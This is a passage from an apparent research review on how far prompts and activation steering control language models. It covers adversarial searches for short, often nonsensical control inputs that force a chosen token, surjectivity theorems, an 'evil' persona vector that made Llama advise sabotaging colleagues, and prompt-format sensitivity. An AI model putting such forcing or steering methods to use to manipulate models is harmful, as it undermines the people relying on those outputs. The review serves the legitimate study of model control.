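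| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model found most probable | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because a model trained to predict text like this would often have chosen the true next token without any control input. Chin and colleagues would not count such a result as control, because it would have happened anyway.

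The second row is better evidence. Without a control input, greedy decoding can choose only one of the 75 target tokens, or 1.3%. With up to ten tokens in front of the passage, the program could get the model to choose more than 85% of them. But this test used only 25 different passages, and 10 for Falcon-40b, so it covers little variety of text.

For the last row, Bhargava and colleagues drew 616 target tokens at random, ranging from the most probable to the least probable. The program failed for more than half of them. But some of the tokens that Falcon-7b had ranked least likely became the most likely with a control input of four tokens or fewer.

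These percentages are minimums, because a better search might have succeeded more often. Longer control inputs might also have reached more targets. Each extra token, up to the ten tested, reduced the remaining failures by a roughly constant factor, but it is not known whether this continues for longer inputs. All three models are old and small by current standards.

### A limit on what attention can cancel

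Bhargava and colleagues also prove a theorem about unreachable outputs, but for a single attention layer rather than a whole model. Let y be the output of attention at some position when the model reads only the state. Let y⊥ be the part of y that is perpendicular to the output someone wants. A control input can't remove the state from the weighted average that attention computes. It can only add more vectors to the average, and these have to cancel y⊥. According to the theorem, no control input of k tokens can do this if

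‖y⊥‖ > kγ, where γ = e^α s M / g

Here M is the length of the longest embedding in the control input, and s is the largest factor by which the value weights can stretch a vector, so no control token's value can be longer than s times M. α is an upper limit on the attention score between a state token and a control token. g is the sum of the exponentials of the attention scores within the state, so it tends to grow as the state gets longer.

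The theorem rules out short control inputs when the existing text moves the output too far in a direction perpendicular to the target. Suppose the state in the toy model is "greet greet greet" and the target output of attention at the last position is (0.5, 0). Without a control input, the output is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the target and has length 1. All the attention scores are 0, so e^α is 1 and g is 3. The embeddings have length 1 and the value weights leave them unchanged, so γ is 1/3. Two control tokens can cancel at most 2/3 of the perpendicular output, so they can't produce the target.

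With three tokens, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so the theorem no longer excludes the target. The target is still unreachable, because even a free choice of vectors of length 1 would require five of them, such as five copies of (0.8, −0.6). The theorem can therefore prove that an output is unreachable but never that it is reachable.

The theorem also leaves out the MLPs, the skip connections and the effect of stacking many layers, and Bhargava and colleagues describe the full problem as open. So the theorem doesn't explain why the search failed for half of the random targets, which might well have been reachable.

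### Existing and being found

The experiments are strong evidence that prompts causally control the model's output. Adding a few tokens before the same passage changed which next word the model ranked most likely, sometimes to one it had ranked among the least likely.

Prompts found by search are much weaker evidence of predictive control. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, different strings of ten tokens. With so many strings, a suitable control input can easily exist. Even if only one string in a trillion trillion worked, there would be about 10²¹ working strings. But looking for one by trying strings at random is hopeless, since a computer that tried a trillion every second would need more than 10²⁵ years to try them all.

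The program found control inputs because it used the model's weights to choose which changes to try, and users of most commercial chatbots don't have the weights. The search doesn't favour readable text, so it often finds nonsensical strings, and a reader couldn't tell which word such a string would produce.

Bhargava and colleagues also found that a target's initial probability was a poor guide to how many control tokens were needed. The only clear pattern was that very probable targets never needed a long control input.

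The person running the search knows what the control input will do in front of that passage, because the program has already tried it. This is predictive control in a narrow sense. But the program ran a new search for each pair of passage and target, so its success rate doesn't measure whether a control input keeps working when the passage changes. Having to repeat the search for every new passage would make this form of control very inconvenient.

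Producing one token is also much easier than producing a long answer. Under greedy decoding, each control input produces one answer, so ten-token control inputs can produce at most 10⁴⁵ answers. There are about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so ten-token inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of them in any model. Producing all of them would take control inputs of about 100 tokens. Bhargava and colleagues tested only single tokens and left longer outputs to future work.

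### Counting only meaningful sentences

Almost all of those 10⁴⁵⁰ strings are gibberish. *Taming AI Bots*, a slightly earlier paper by Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), considers only meaningful sentences, which it defines as those someone could put together from pieces of text found on the internet. It calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads to that sentence with a probability close to 1 in a limited number of steps.

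This definition concerns whole sentences, which are closer to what users want than single tokens are. Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model is controllable in this sense. Their argument depends on whether the model is *surjective*, meaning that every possible output comes from at least one input.

They consider a conversation in which the user and the model take turns adding a token, and ask when the user can control the last ℓ tokens. They prove that this requires a form of surjectivity, meaning that for any choice of the most recent ℓ − 2 tokens and any output, some choice of the earlier tokens must lead to that output. They also prove that a much stronger condition is sufficient, namely that changing one particular token, with all the others fixed, can produce every possible output, each from exactly one choice of that token.

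But Soatto and colleagues don't show that a trained model meets either of their conditions for controllability, so the claim that actual models are controllable is still a hypothesis. They postulate that a well-trained model is surjective, and say they offer no experimental evidence for their arguments, only limited tests of the assumptions. The search on Falcon-7b doesn't support the stronger condition, since it reached fewer than half of the random targets even with ten adjustable tokens.

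Bhargava and colleagues object that restricting the theory to meaningful sentences makes it hard to use, because it leaves out unusual inputs. Soatto and colleagues themselves write that one can't predict the reachable set of a model that has been fed gibberish. The objection seems right about inputs, because some of the most effective control inputs may be gibberish, but it is less convincing about outputs, since a user loses nothing if a random string is unreachable. A more useful definition would allow any input but count only meaningful outputs. The test with true next tokens comes close to this, but it covers only one token at a time.

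### Testing ordinary requests

More recent work studies what people can achieve with requests they might actually write. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked models for a story with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and measured the result with a separate scoring model. If the score was wrong, an automatic reply told the model the requested level and the level it had produced. A level counted as controllable if the model could reach it, within a tolerance of 0.1, from at least 90% of a set of conversation openings.

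Their method comes with a statistical guarantee that needs no access to the weights. Suppose that the possible results fall into N groups, and that we want to find every group that the requests produce with a probability of at least p. The chance of missing a particular one in m attempts is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of them is at most

N(1 − p)^m

If each of ten groups has a 0.05 probability of turning up on each attempt, 104 attempts bring the chance of missing at least one group below 5%. A group that never turns up is then probably rare for this kind of request, though an unusual prompt outside the test might still produce it.

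Cheng and colleagues ran the formality test on three small models. With a plain request, none covered the whole range of formality within five turns, and all tended to be too formal. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. Feedback did not bring the answers steadily closer to the target, and the models often overshot it.

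The examples may help partly because a formality of 0.3 has no agreed meaning. A model can't infer the scorer's scale from the number alone, and neither could a human writer. The failure of requests without examples is therefore weak evidence that a model would fail at a request such as "make this a little less formal".

Cheng and colleagues use *calibration* to mean how well a model follows the request, which is also different from whether it can cover the range. A model that answers requests for 0.2 with 0.8 and requests for 0.8 with 0.2 can produce both levels but gets every request wrong. Someone who knew about the reversal could still get the level they wanted, so poor calibration doesn't rule out predictive control if the errors are regular. With five examples, Qwen3-4B had a median error of 0.09. The larger Qwen3-14B, without examples, had an average error of about 0.25, compared with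 0.33 for choosing levels at random.

The results depended heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for an even or odd number, or for a string of a given length up to ten, but poorly calibrated for formality. Larger Qwen models generally did better, and switching from greedy decoding to sampling didn't change the overall pattern. The guarantees apply only to the chosen requests, scorer and conversation openings. The largest language model tested had 14 billion weights, so the figures are weak evidence about today's leading models.

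### Any output, if the input can be any vector

Soatto and colleagues postulated surjectivity, and Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove a version of it in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. In most current transformers, each step normalises its input x, computes b(x) from the result, and adds this to x through the skip connection, so the output is x + b(x). Because normalised vectors have a limited length, b(x) can't exceed a certain size, however large x is.

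The function x + sin x is a simple example. Suppose we want an input that gives 5. Since sin x always lies between −1 and 1, the function is at most 5 at x = 4 and at least 5 at x = 6. It has no jumps, so it must equal 5 at some x from 4 to 6. The same reasoning works for any other number.

For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. To reach an output y, they consider the map that sends x to y − b(x). Since b(x) is bounded, this map sends a large enough ball into itself, so some point satisfies x = y − b(x), or x + b(x) = y. Each step can therefore produce any output, and so can a stack of steps.

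This result applies to trained models because it doesn't depend on the particular weights that training produced. Jiang and Haghtalab also tested it on GPT-2, using 20 sentences from news articles written years after the model was trained and 25 strings of random words. A program found input vectors that made the model output each of the 45 texts.

But the inputs were vectors that the program could adjust freely, one for each position, and a user can only enter words. In the toy model, "Bye" is unreachable from "greet" with words. If we could put the vector (0, −5) in front of "greet", the last state would be (0, −1), "Bye" would have a score of 2, and the other two answers would have scores of 0. Jiang and Haghtalab say explicitly that their theorem doesn't directly apply to prompts. (The gap between words and vectors also leaves room for hidden states that no prompt can produce.)

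Surjectivity fails even for vectors once the model continues from its own output. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a transformer that feeds its output vector back in as the next input, much as Coconut does in latent reasoning. The skip connections carry the first output into the second, and the layers can add only a limited amount. So the second output must lie within a limited distance of the first, and no prompt can produce certain pairs of outputs. This doesn't rule out any pair of words, because an ordinary model chooses a word after each step and feeds back that word's embedding instead of the output vector.

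Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that an input may exist even if no one can find it efficiently. One easy case is asking the model to repeat a text, but they point out that the user must then already know the text. Such a request is also at least as long as the answer, so it is consistent with the limit on what ten tokens can reach.

### Prompts as programs

A prompt could also determine what a model computes, not just which words it writes. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it is given the right prompt. A function is computable if some computer program could calculate it, given enough time and memory. The transformer's weights stay the same for every function, and the prompt acts as its program.

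The theorem shows only that a suitable transformer exists. The weights of models that companies have trained might work quite differently, and the theorem doesn't show that a request in plain English would be the right program.

A prompt can make the transformer in the theorem compute any computable function, but no procedure could predict what every prompt would make it do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish, and the same limit applies to a transformer that can run any program. Programmers can still write useful programs because they build them from instructions whose effects they know, and they rarely need to predict what a random string of code would do.

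## Hidden states that no prompt can produce

Activation steering is the clearest exception to the claim that tokens determine every hidden state. Someone other than the prompt's author adds a vector to the hidden states during the forward pass, so the states depend on both the tokens and that vector.

If another prompt would have led to the same hidden states, steering is only a shortcut to something prompts can already do. Otherwise, it puts the model in states that users can't reach by typing.

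### Making a steering vector

Steering replaces a hidden state h with

h + λv

where v is the *steering vector* and the number λ sets its strength. The usual choice for v is a *difference of means*. The researcher collects one set of prompts with some property, such as politeness, and another set without it, and records the state at the last token of each prompt in a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average state for the first set minus the average state for the second.

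In the toy model, "formal greet" ends in the state (0.5, 1.5) and "casual greet" in (−0.5, 1.5). With one prompt in each set, v is the difference between these states, (1, 0). Adding v to the state of "greet", (0, 2), gives (1, 2) and raises the probability of "Hello" from 0.5 to 0.982, although the word "formal" isn't in the context.

No prompt leaves the toy model in the state (1, 2). The second coordinate can be 2 only if every word in the prompt is "greet", and then the first coordinate is 0.

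### Countably many prompts

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that the same thing almost always happens in real models. Prompts are *countable*, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if they had no maximum length. The states that prompts produce, called *natural* states, are therefore countable too. But hidden states are vectors of real numbers, which form a continuous space, so almost all points in that space are not natural states.

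The paper's first result is that a steering vector v drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of moving one prompt's hidden state exactly onto another's. To do so, v would have to equal the difference between the two states, and there are only countably many such differences.

Difference-of-means vectors need a separate argument because they aren't random. The weights determine both the vector and the natural states, so the vector might happen to lead from one natural state to another. It does in the toy model, where adding (1, 0) to the state of "casual greet" gives exactly the state of "formal greet". This happens because each set contains only one prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that when each set contains at least two prompts, the steered state almost surely matches no natural state.

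The proof follows the one for injectivity by Nikolaou and colleagues, but uses the squared distance between a steered state and a natural one. It again needs only one setting of the weights where that distance isn't zero. If the two prompts have different lengths, for example, we can set the layers' weights and the token embeddings to zero, so that each state is the vector for its position. The states could then match only if all the prompts in one set had the first prompt's length and all those in the other set had the second's.

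Mishra and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the prompts vary in length. They also assume that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set, which is doubtful in practice because chat software usually puts the same marker at the start of every prompt. The theorem probably still holds without this second assumption, which only helps to find suitable weights, and other weights might also work.

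In the third result, an adversary may choose v so that a steered state matches a natural one, but the match almost surely fails at the next position. In the toy model, adding one more "greet" to both prompts makes the steered state of "casual greet greet" (0.67, 1.67) and the natural state of "formal greet greet" (0.33, 1.67).

### Trying to invert a steered state

Mishra and colleagues also tested SipIt, the algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states, on steered states. They steered three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, with a *persona vector* for "evil". A persona vector is a difference-of-means vector for a character trait. The ten test prompts were questions such as how to get ahead quickly in a career. Without steering, Llama recommended clear goals and a strong network, but with steering it advised the user not to waste time on mediocre people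 and not to hesitate to sabotage others.

SipIt recovered the prompts from the natural states. It failed on the steered states at the first token for every prompt and model, because no token in the vocabulary produced a state close enough to count as a match. When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually recovered the original question, and the model gave its ordinary answer to it.

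This fits the theorem, but it is weak evidence about what other prompts could do. SipIt looks for a prompt of the same length whose states match position by position. The first state depends only on the first token, and a single token could hardly express a persona. A user who wanted evil career advice would put an instruction before the question. SipIt doesn't test such prompts, because the instruction makes the prompt longer and moves every word of the question to a later position.

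### What an exact mismatch is worth

The theorem is also less informative than it sounds, because almost any small change to a hidden state gives a state that no prompt produces. Adding 0.000001 to one number in the state would almost surely be enough, and would hardly ever change a word of the reply. Rounding errors on a busy server also move states away from their exact values, but prompts can still produce the resulting answers.

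Counting is also less decisive on a real computer, because rounding leaves a finite number of possible states, and there are more long prompts than states. So counting alone can't show that no prompt produces a particular state. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover rounded weights, though they got similar results with a 4-bit version of Llama.

It would be more useful to know how close a steered state comes to a natural one, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer some evidence. They trained a steering method to imitate the changes that a successful prompt makes to the hidden states, and measured the relative error

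‖Δprompt − Δsteer‖ / ‖Δprompt‖

Here Δprompt is the change that the prompt makes to a state, and Δsteer is the change that steering makes. An error of 0 means that steering imitates the prompt perfectly, and an error of 1 means that it does no better than leaving the model alone. A test in Llama-3.2-3B compared steering with instructions to be sycophantic, that is, to flatter the user. From layer 10 onwards, the best steering method had a lower error than differently worded instructions for the same trait. The steered states almost surely matched no prompt's states exactly, but they were closer to the original prompt's states than another good prompt's states were.

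This doesn't hold for all steering. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector at a single layer, the error in that layer rose above 1, so the steered states resembled prompted ones less than unsteered states did. The error fell below 1 in later layers. They also found that prompts change the states at some tokens a lot and at others hardly at all, whereas common steering methods add the same vector at every token.

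Even a state far from every natural state can have the same effect on later tokens as a prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows how this works for a single attention head, which computes a weighted average of the tokens' values. Suppose an existing token has a weight of 2 and a value of 3, and an added prompt token has a weight of 1 and a value of 6. Together they contribute 2 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 12 to the weighted sum and 3 to the total weight. If steering instead gives the existing token a weight of 3 and a value of 4, that token alone contributes the same amounts, so the average is the same as with the added prompt token.

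To do this, the steering vector has to adjust the token's weight and its value separately. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable vector exists if some direction in the hidden state changes the weight but not the value. They hold all other states fixed, and the vector depends on the prompt and on the token reading the average. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match generally became less accurate with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens. Their result therefore doesn't establish that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model.

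### A behaviour that is beyond prompts

Different states can also lead to the same behaviour. In the toy model, "casual greet formal" ends in the state (1, 0.33), which gives "Hello" a probability of 0.982, the same as the steered state (1, 2) does. Mishra and colleagues found a similar case in Llama-3.2-1B. They put an answer that steering had produced into the prompt and told the model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its hidden states didn't match the steered ones.

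Ordinary instructions can elicit the evil persona, which contradicts a claim Mishra and colleagues make in one place, that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. The claim also doesn't follow from their theorem. Heyman and Vandeputte used ordinary instructions to elicit three traits, including "evil". The average trait score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 91.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, 95.7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 71.6 in Qwen2.5-7B.

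To prove that no prompt can produce a behaviour, one would need a limit on what any prompt can do to the output, and a steered output outside that limit. The answer "Bye" is such a case in the toy model. Its score is positive only if the second coordinate of the last state is negative, and no prompt makes that coordinate negative. Steering can. Suppose we take the average state of the prompts "formal" and "casual", which is (0, 0), and subtract the average state of "greet" and "greet greet", which is (0, 2). This gives the steering vector v = (0, −2). With λ = 1.5, it moves the state of "greet" from (0, 2) to (0, −1), and the probability of "Bye" rises to 0.787.

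None of these papers gives a limit like this for a trained model. Without one, the best evidence that no prompt can produce a behaviour would be a long, unsuccessful search for such a prompt. The searchers would have to define the behaviour by its outputs and allow some tolerance, for instance "gives ruthless advice on 90% of new questions while still answering them sensibly", then try instructions, worked examples and automatically optimised text. Matching a single answer would be a poor test, because a prompt can often include the answer and an instruction to copy it.

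### Soft prompts

A *soft prompt* is a set of vectors placed in front of the embeddings of an ordinary prompt. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model gives the desired output, while the model's weights stay the same. The vectors usually match no token's embedding, so nobody could type them.

Soft prompts are therefore between prompting and steering. They enter the model at the input, as words do, and nothing alters the forward pass after that. But they can vary continuously, as steering vectors can, so the argument that relies on prompts being countable doesn't apply to them. The vector (0, −5), which made "Bye" reachable from "greet" in the toy model, is a soft prompt.

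Mishra and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover soft prompts. In a preliminary trial on Llama-3.2-1B, they optimised between 1 and 15 soft tokens to reproduce a steered answer, but none of the soft prompts succeeded. Replacing the soft tokens with the nearest real ones also failed. The trial is weak evidence about what soft prompts can do in general, because the optimisation may have missed a solution.

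Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem implies that, for most current designs, some list of input vectors would produce the steered states of any given text without steering, if the vectors at all positions can vary. The trial was more restrictive because it kept the original words and changed only what came before them. The match would also cover only that text, because steering usually continues to alter each new state once the model starts to write, while the input vectors stay fixed.

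### Prompting and steering compared

For anyone who wants to control a model, the success rate and side effects matter more than whether the states are natural. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the first large comparison. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers across two Gemma models. The models were asked to follow ordinary instructions while also bringing in a concept. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

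Prompting scored 0.894 on average, while difference-of-means steering scored 0.239. The best steering method in the study, ReFT-r1, which learns its vector from example answers, scored 0.543. The comparison was not biased against steering, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and used the best, but used only one prompt, which another language model wrote from a description of the concept.

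Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the instruction. This main side effect explains much of the low score, because a vector strong enough to bring the bridge into every answer can also stop the model from answering the question.

A direction that identifies a concept well may still be bad at producing it. The directions found by linear probes scored 0.940 at detecting concepts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored 0.098 out of 2 when used as steering vectors.

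The original study also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into many labelled parts, and they scored only 0.165 as a source of steering vectors. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the labels were partly responsible for the low score. With better selection and labelling, they got close to the score of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, but this was still well below the score of prompting.

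Heyman and Vandeputte's imitation method steers at every layer and computes a separate steering strength for each token from that token's hidden state. The table compares it with the other methods on the two parts of the AxBench test that use layer 20.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of prompting, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
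| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original labels | 0.151 | 0.191 |

So steering can beat prompting on this test, though only slightly on the larger model. It did so by putting more of the concept into the answers, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

Prompting and steering also work well together. In a test of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time when given only the instruction, 71.9% with only the best steering, and 93.1% with the instruction plus a form of steering at one layer. Its answers stayed about as coherent as before. For Mistral-7B, the combination raised compliance from 61.8% to 85.5% but lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

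Steering can work almost as well as prompting when the request is broad, but it does worse when the request is specific. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to do so by stressing one's own choices, and the narrowest to include the word "self-authored". They combined scores for the target, the instruction and fluency into one score from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored around 3.0 at every level. Between the broad and narrowest targets, the best steering method fell from 2.94 to 1.72, and difference-of-means steering fell from 2.76 to 0.07.

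This makes sense because a prompt can contain the required word, while a difference of means averages over many examples, which keeps what they have in common and blurs the details. Heyman and Vandeputte mention a related limit, that a single vector for "divide the answer into sections" can't specify how many sections.

But prompts can fail when they go against what a model already tends to do. Zhu and Zhu had models solve maths problems and end with the answer either in a box, using a standard formatting command, or in plain text. Prompting worked well for the box, but steering gave better control for plain text. They suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so the plain-text instruction has to overcome that tendency.

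In the same study, Zhu and Zhu reduced the side effects of steering by steering only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to accuracy on exam questions and maths problems. It could also influence the format of a final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. The effect of a short intervention can last because later tokens attend to the altered states, and because the first words of a reply become part of the context for the rest. Zhu and Zhu didn't determine how much each contributes.

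The effects of steering are also hard to predict, since the right strength isn't known in advance. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, a 2025 study of 50 behaviours, found that increasing the strength makes a trait more pronounced up to a point and then weakens it, and that this response differs between kinds of behaviour. How clearly the vector separated the two sets of examples didn't predict whether steering would work, so people who can edit the hidden states directly still have to test what each edit does.

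## Forecasting what a change to the prompt will do

Predictive control requires forecasting the effect of a change to the prompt before the model runs. Someone who adds "please" to a question, or puts a few worked examples in front of it, usually expects the change to do something, and researchers can check whether it does. How predictable the effect is depends heavily on the kind of change. The effects of rewording a prompt are hard to foresee, especially on a single question, but the average effect of adding more examples of a behaviour follows a short formula quite well.

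### A missing colon

The best-known measurements of rewording concern changes that few human readers would notice. A prompt for a classification task might use the format "Passage: … Answer: …", with the text to classify in the first gap. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, split such formats into parts, such as the label words, their capitalisation, the separator after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of any options. For each part except the label words, they listed variants that people commonly use. They treated two formats as equivalent if they had the same structure and label words and differed only in these variants.

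One study took 53 tasks and drew ten equivalent formats at random for each, keeping the instruction and the worked examples the same. The *spread*, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst, had a median of 7.5 percentage points and exceeded 70 on several tasks. One task was to say whether a stereotype in a passage concerned gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the colons probably pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

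Ten formats are a small sample, so the true spreads are larger. To limit the computation needed to search 320 formats, Sclar and colleagues tested them on small batches of questions and concentrated on those that looked most likely to be the best or the worst. For GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's main models, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

They also tested whether successive small edits moved accuracy in the same direction. They changed one detail of a format, then another, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. This happened in 32.4% of cases for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Three different numbers in random order will steadily rise or steadily fall 33.3% of the time, so the accuracies were no more orderly than chance.

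A format that worked well for one model wasn't reliably good for another. When one of two Llama-2 models led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with a different format 14% of the time.

The formats still had a clear effect on the hidden states. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt used from a 100-number summary of the last hidden state. It was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they examined. This is causal control without much predictive control, because each format changed the hidden states in a recognisable way, but it was hard to predict whether a format would help.

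### "Please" and "I order you"

The models in those tests are long out of date. A series of reports from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, covers newer models. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini every question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

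On one question, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one of these openings than with the other, and on another question the difference was 63 points in the opposite direction. The answers varied from trial to trial even at temperature zero, as they did in the Feynman experiment. But with 100 independent trials per opening, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance can't plausibly explain either gap.

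Across all 198 questions, the gaps between the two wordings nearly cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that a model answered correctly in most of its trials. By this measure, GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with "I order" than with "Please", a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "Please", but this was the only significant difference among many comparisons of wording, so it could be chance too.

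Chance alone can produce this kind of cancellation. Suppose a new phrase raises or lowers the accuracy on each question by 20 points, with the direction decided by a coin toss. The average over 198 questions will typically change by 20/√198, or about 1.4 points. A phrase can therefore have a large effect on nearly every question while barely changing the overall score.

Removing an instruction from the standard prompt had a more consistent effect. The instruction told the model to write "The correct answer is" followed by its answer. Without it, the share of questions that the model got right in all 100 trials fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, but the share that it got right in most trials hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without changing which questions they could usually answer.

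Threats and bribes had small average effects as well. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested eight additions to a prompt on five models and two sets of questions. The additions included an offer of a trillion dollars and "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" The threats didn't meaningfully improve overall performance, although Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had said that models tend to do better when threatened. A long story about a mother with cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by about 10 points on one of the two sets, but had no comparable effect on the other models.

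Accuracy on individual questions rose by up to 36 points and fell by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to predict which questions will benefit from which phrase. The conclusion is plausible, but these swings are weaker evidence than the earlier ones because each question had only 25 trials per prompt. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of 14 points, so a gap of 36 is about 2.5 standard errors. With 198 questions, eight additions and five models, there are 7,920 comparisons on GPQA Diamond alone. Chance could easily produce some gaps of that size, which would be unpredictable even in principle.

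### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Rewording a prompt may lower a model's score even though its answer is still correct, because the new wording can change how the model phrases that answer. If the expected answer is "a physician" and the model writes "a doctor", a scoring program that compares words will count an error.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates per set that differed in wording and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. For multiple-choice questions, the usual automatic method counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice, without reading a written answer. Hua and colleagues compared this with letting the model write freely and having a second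 language model judge whether the reply matched the correct answer.

The difference was very large for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under the automatic method, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point.

Better scoring also made comparisons between models more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and computed the average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means that every template gives the same order. For each question set, people then checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The last column below gives the share of these questions that the model got right with some templates and wrong with others.

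| Question set | Rank correlation, automatic scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 12% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. The automatic scoring method for MATH was already good because it recognised different ways of writing the same formula. It gave stable rankings without a judge, which supports the argument that bad scoring caused much of the instability elsewhere.

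Hua and colleagues' conclusion from the human checks, that templates have minimal impact on correctness, seems too strong. Across all six sets, 27% of the questions had mixed results, and on GPQA Diamond nearly half did. But a question counts as mixed if even one of its 12 results differs from the rest, so these figures exaggerate the effect of a single change of template. The study also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, as 0.81 over all the questions and 0.67 on GPQA Diamond. These values imply that switching between two randomly chosen templates changes whether the answer is right on at most about 9% of questions overall, and at most 16% on GPQA Diamond.

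So better scoring removes most of the variation in average accuracy but leaves some on individual questions, mainly the hard ones. The Wharton reports show roughly this pattern, with steady overall scores but widely varying scores on some questions.

It is less clear how much of the 2023 result would hold under the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues recommend. Sclar and colleagues used two other automatic methods. Changing a single detail of a format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when they compared the beginning of the output with the expected answer, and in 11% when they compared the probabilities of the valid options. The colons may therefore have lowered the score more than they worsened the model's answers.

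### Adding examples

A prompt can show a model how to behave by including example questions with answers, which is called *in-context learning*. With enough examples, a model may begin to answer new questions in the same way. The effect of adding examples is easier to describe than the effect of adding a new phrase, because the number of examples is a single quantity.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for this. They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that its answers should fit a certain persona and that they shouldn't. If p is the probability of the first hypothesis, its *odds* are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio, which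 is how probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the second. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after the examples = prior log-odds + evidence from the examples

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Earlier studies had found that later examples add less than the first few, so Bigelow and colleagues use N to a power below 1. They also assume that the persona corresponds to a direction in the hidden states, in which case steering along that direction adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each unit of strength, m. This gives

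log-odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ sets how much evidence the examples provide, and α sets how quickly later examples lose their value. Steering therefore acts like a change in the prior. The probability that the model gives the persona's answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

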